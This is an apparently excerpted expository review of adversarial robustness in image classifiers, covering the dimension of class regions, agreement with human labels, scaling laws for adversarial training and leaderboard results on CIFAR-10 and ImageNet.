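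In real networks, the measured squared distance from noise to a region fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images of other classes closely followed this trend but were slightly smaller. This similarity makes the distances relevant to robustness but doesn't show that dimension determines them.

### Does high dimension cause the vulnerability?

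Strictly speaking, the region where a network gives a class a probability above 0.9 has the full input dimension of 3,072 for every network. The probability is a continuous function of the input, so if it exceeds 0.9 at some input, it also exceeds 0.9 throughout a small ball around that input. Full dimension alone is not a flaw, because a robust classifier must assign each class's label to the whole full-dimensional tube around that class's data manifold.

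The participation ratio avoids this objection because a thin tube hardly changes it. Suppose the natural images of a class have a participation ratio of 10 and each pixel value varies with a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding independent noise of up to 8/255 to every value spreads the images across all 3,072 dimensions but raises the ratio only to about 10.1. The ratio of 250 measured in the most robust networks is far more than the tube requires, which shows that these networks also confidently label many inputs far from any photograph.

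In general, a classifier can be robust even if the regions it assigns to classes are high-dimensional, although robustness on photographs might require low-dimensional regions. For example, the robust threshold between two parallel patches assigns half of the cube to each class. Each half has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072, and random noise lies in or near both.

Part of the result follows from the sampling method. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, and a million samples of it would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, or about 131,000 for ImageNet-sized noise. The values for standard networks are almost the same because a tiny change is enough to make these networks confidently classify noise as a cat, so the samples remain essentially noise. For a robust network, the algorithm has to move the samples much farther, and they lose more of their initial randomness.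 Participation ratio and distance from the starting noise therefore largely measure the same thing, so their correlation is weak evidence that either causes the other.

The confidence threshold of 0.9 is another problem. Standard networks are often at least 95 per cent confident about photographs, but robust ones are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident about those they label correctly. The sampled region therefore includes most photographs of the class for a standard network but excludes most of them for a robust one. Rescaling a network's scores would move inputs across the threshold without changing any labels. The sampler also failed on one class in each of two highly robust networks, including the top entry on the main public leaderboard.

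None of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional regions. Adversarial training may make a network's output change more slowly, which could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy without one causing the other. A direct test would be to train networks to shrink these regions, without adversarial training, and see whether robust accuracy rises. No independent group seems to have published such a test or a replication.

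### An earlier study with the opposite trend

An earlier measurement weakens the idea that low dimension generally accompanies robustness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) cut input space with random flat slices. Two flat sets in d-dimensional space usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least d, which is why a line in a room usually meets a plane but misses another line. Starting from a training image of another class, an optimiser searched each slice for an input that the network assigned to the target class with high probability. The dimension of the smallest slice in which it reliably succeeded estimates the codimension of the region containing such inputs.

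All ten CIFAR-10 classes had regions of more than 3,000 dimensions, in agreement with the later study. But the regions had more dimensions in networks that were wider, trained on more images, or more robust to random noise and 15 common kinds of image corruption. Of the methods Fort and colleagues tried, only averaging the outputs of several networks both improved performance and lowered the dimension.

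The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Resistance to random corruption is a much weaker property than resistance to a deliberate attack. The two measures of dimension also differ: the slices measure how much of the surroundings a region covers as seen from a given image, whereas the participation ratio measures variance. Together, the studies show that the sign of the relationship depends on the kinds of robustness and dimension measured.

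### Agreement with human vision

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robustness makes a network classify images as people do, as recognisable samples from the most robust networks might suggest. They worked on ImageNet with images from BigGAN, the generator that Pope and colleagues had used to check their dimension estimates. They searched the generator's inputs for images that two robust networks confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 such images.

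Each of the four networks agreed with individual people 49 to 51 per cent of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched an individual's answer about 86 per cent of the time. None of the four networks did clearly better than the others. The design guarantees an average of 50 per cent, because the two networks always disagree and exactly one of them matches any given answer, so the informative result is the comparison between networks.

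Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. Since people could label these images consistently, the networks' disagreements with human vision are not confined to noise. However, the images were chosen to be difficult, and some do not look natural, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary photographs.

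### Scaling laws for adversarial training

The other line of research asks how far larger networks and more data can raise robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional network, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from several generators of varying quality. For data of a fixed quality, they fitted the loss under attack by

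loss = A/W^a + B/N^b + E,

where W is the number of parameters, N the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is what remains with unlimited amounts of both. Better synthetic images lowered both B and E. With good images, the most efficient way to spend more computation was to increase W and N at about the same rate.

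The fit indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters and the same budget did about one percentage point better. A larger network, trained on 500 million images, many of them used more than once, reached 73.7 per cent robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, about 3 points above the old record. Its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

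Even with perfect synthetic data and unlimited computation, the fitted curve for robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This estimate extends the curve nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment and assumes the same kind of network and training method.

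To test whether people could do better, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of these to be invalid because the altered image no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most people made the same mistake as the network. If people would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5 per cent and the human figure to 96.5 per cent.

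This bears on whether a robust classifier exists, which the measured separation between CIFAR-10 photographs could not settle. An attack can apparently turn a small, ambiguous picture of a horse into a plausible picture of something else, and then no classifier can give both pictures the same label and be correct by human standards. The exact share of such pictures is uncertain because the only participants were three members of the research team. The attacks were also designed to fool a network, and attacks designed to fool people might produce more such pictures.

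### The best results as of late 2026

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, scores networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score if a more specialised attack reduces its accuracy further. Its CIFAR-10 list begins with Mądry and colleagues' method, at 44.0 per cent, and in 2026 Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still at the top, at 73.7 per cent. A modified version of that network scored 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack, but an attack designed for the modification reduced this to 73.1 per cent.

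Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher figure, not listed on the leaderboard, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their network reached 75.0 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.8 per cent ordinary accuracy. They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. Their larger transformer scored 72.2 per cent under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the data, so much of the gain came from extending training to 10,000 passes.

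*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports what appears to be the highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.0 per cent at a radius of 4/255, which is 11.4 points above the previous best. Its transformer had about a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
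| Ambient dimension, d | 3,072 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Estimate of k by Pope and colleagues, 20 neighbours | 26 | 23 | 43 |
| Number of classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| ℓ∞ radius | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Best robust accuracy | 75.0% | 44.1% | 71.0% |

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design. The robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in the survey date from 2024, so either progress on this benchmark has slowed or researchers have moved on to other problems.

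### What the synthetic images add

The generators behind the CIFAR-10 records learned from the same 50,000 training images as the classifiers, so the leaderboard lists those networks as using no extra data. The generated images still improve robustness considerably. In a shorter experiment with a smaller transformer, Wu and colleagues got 57 per cent robust accuracy under a 40-step attack when they trained on real images alone, and 74 per cent when they trained on a mix of nine generated images for every real one.

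So 50,000 labelled images, together with whatever assumptions about pictures are built into the generator, are enough to reach about 75 per cent. Adversarial training on those images alone does not reach that figure. At least this part of the gap reflects how training uses the examples, not a lower limit on how many labelled examples robust learning needs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) is consistent with this. It used a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal, which improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

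### Is the cost set by k or by d?

The robustness that networks have achieved so far did not require a number of parameters exponential in d. The worst-case bound for separated data in 3,072 dimensions exceeds 10³⁵⁷ parameters, while networks with a few hundred million withstand attacks on three quarters of CIFAR-10 images. The remaining quarter could still require far more parameters, and some of those images no longer show their original class after the attack.

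Images with more coordinates take more computation to process. Wang and colleagues reduced this computation by training mostly on images shrunk from 224 to 112 pixels across, then briefly at full size. In a test on a smaller network, this cut computation by about three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points, from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent. The network could therefore learn most of what it needed from a quarter of the coordinates.

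The rules Nd and Nk for a smooth fit to N examples are harder to test because it is unclear which examples to count. With the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images, Nd is 1.5 × 10⁸, about the size of the best networks, and Nk is only 1.3 × 10⁶. With 300 million synthetic images, Nd is 9 × 10¹¹ and Nk is 8 × 10⁹, both far above the networks' actual sizes. The rules also apply only to networks that fit the noise in their labels, and a network that sees each image once or twice may not fit that noise.

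Comparing datasets also leaves open whether the network size and data needed for robustness depend more on k or on d. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, d grows 49-fold and the estimate of k grows by about two thirds. The record network for ImageNet has roughly three times as many parameters as the one for CIFAR-10 and was trained on roughly four times as many distinct images. This modest growth seems to fit a dependence on k better than one on d. But the ImageNet perturbation radius is half as large, the two networks have different designs, and nobody has shown that either is close to the smallest that could achieve the same robustness.

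CIFAR-100 shows that neither dimension is enough to predict robust accuracy. It has the same d as CIFAR-10, a slightly lower estimate of k, the same number of training images and the same attack radius, yet the best robust accuracy is 31 points lower. It has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images per class, and ordinary accuracy is lower too. The arrangement of the labels evidently has a large effect on robust accuracy.

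Scaling laws could in principle show which of the two dimensions matters, because in theory the exponents a and b shrink as the relevant dimension grows. But Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their laws to only one dataset, so neither d nor k varied. Their finding that W and N should grow together doesn't identify the relevant dimension either, since it follows whenever a and b are about equal, whichever dimension determines them. A decisive experiment would repeat the fit on generated images while varying k and d separately, as Pope and colleagues did for ordinary accuracy.
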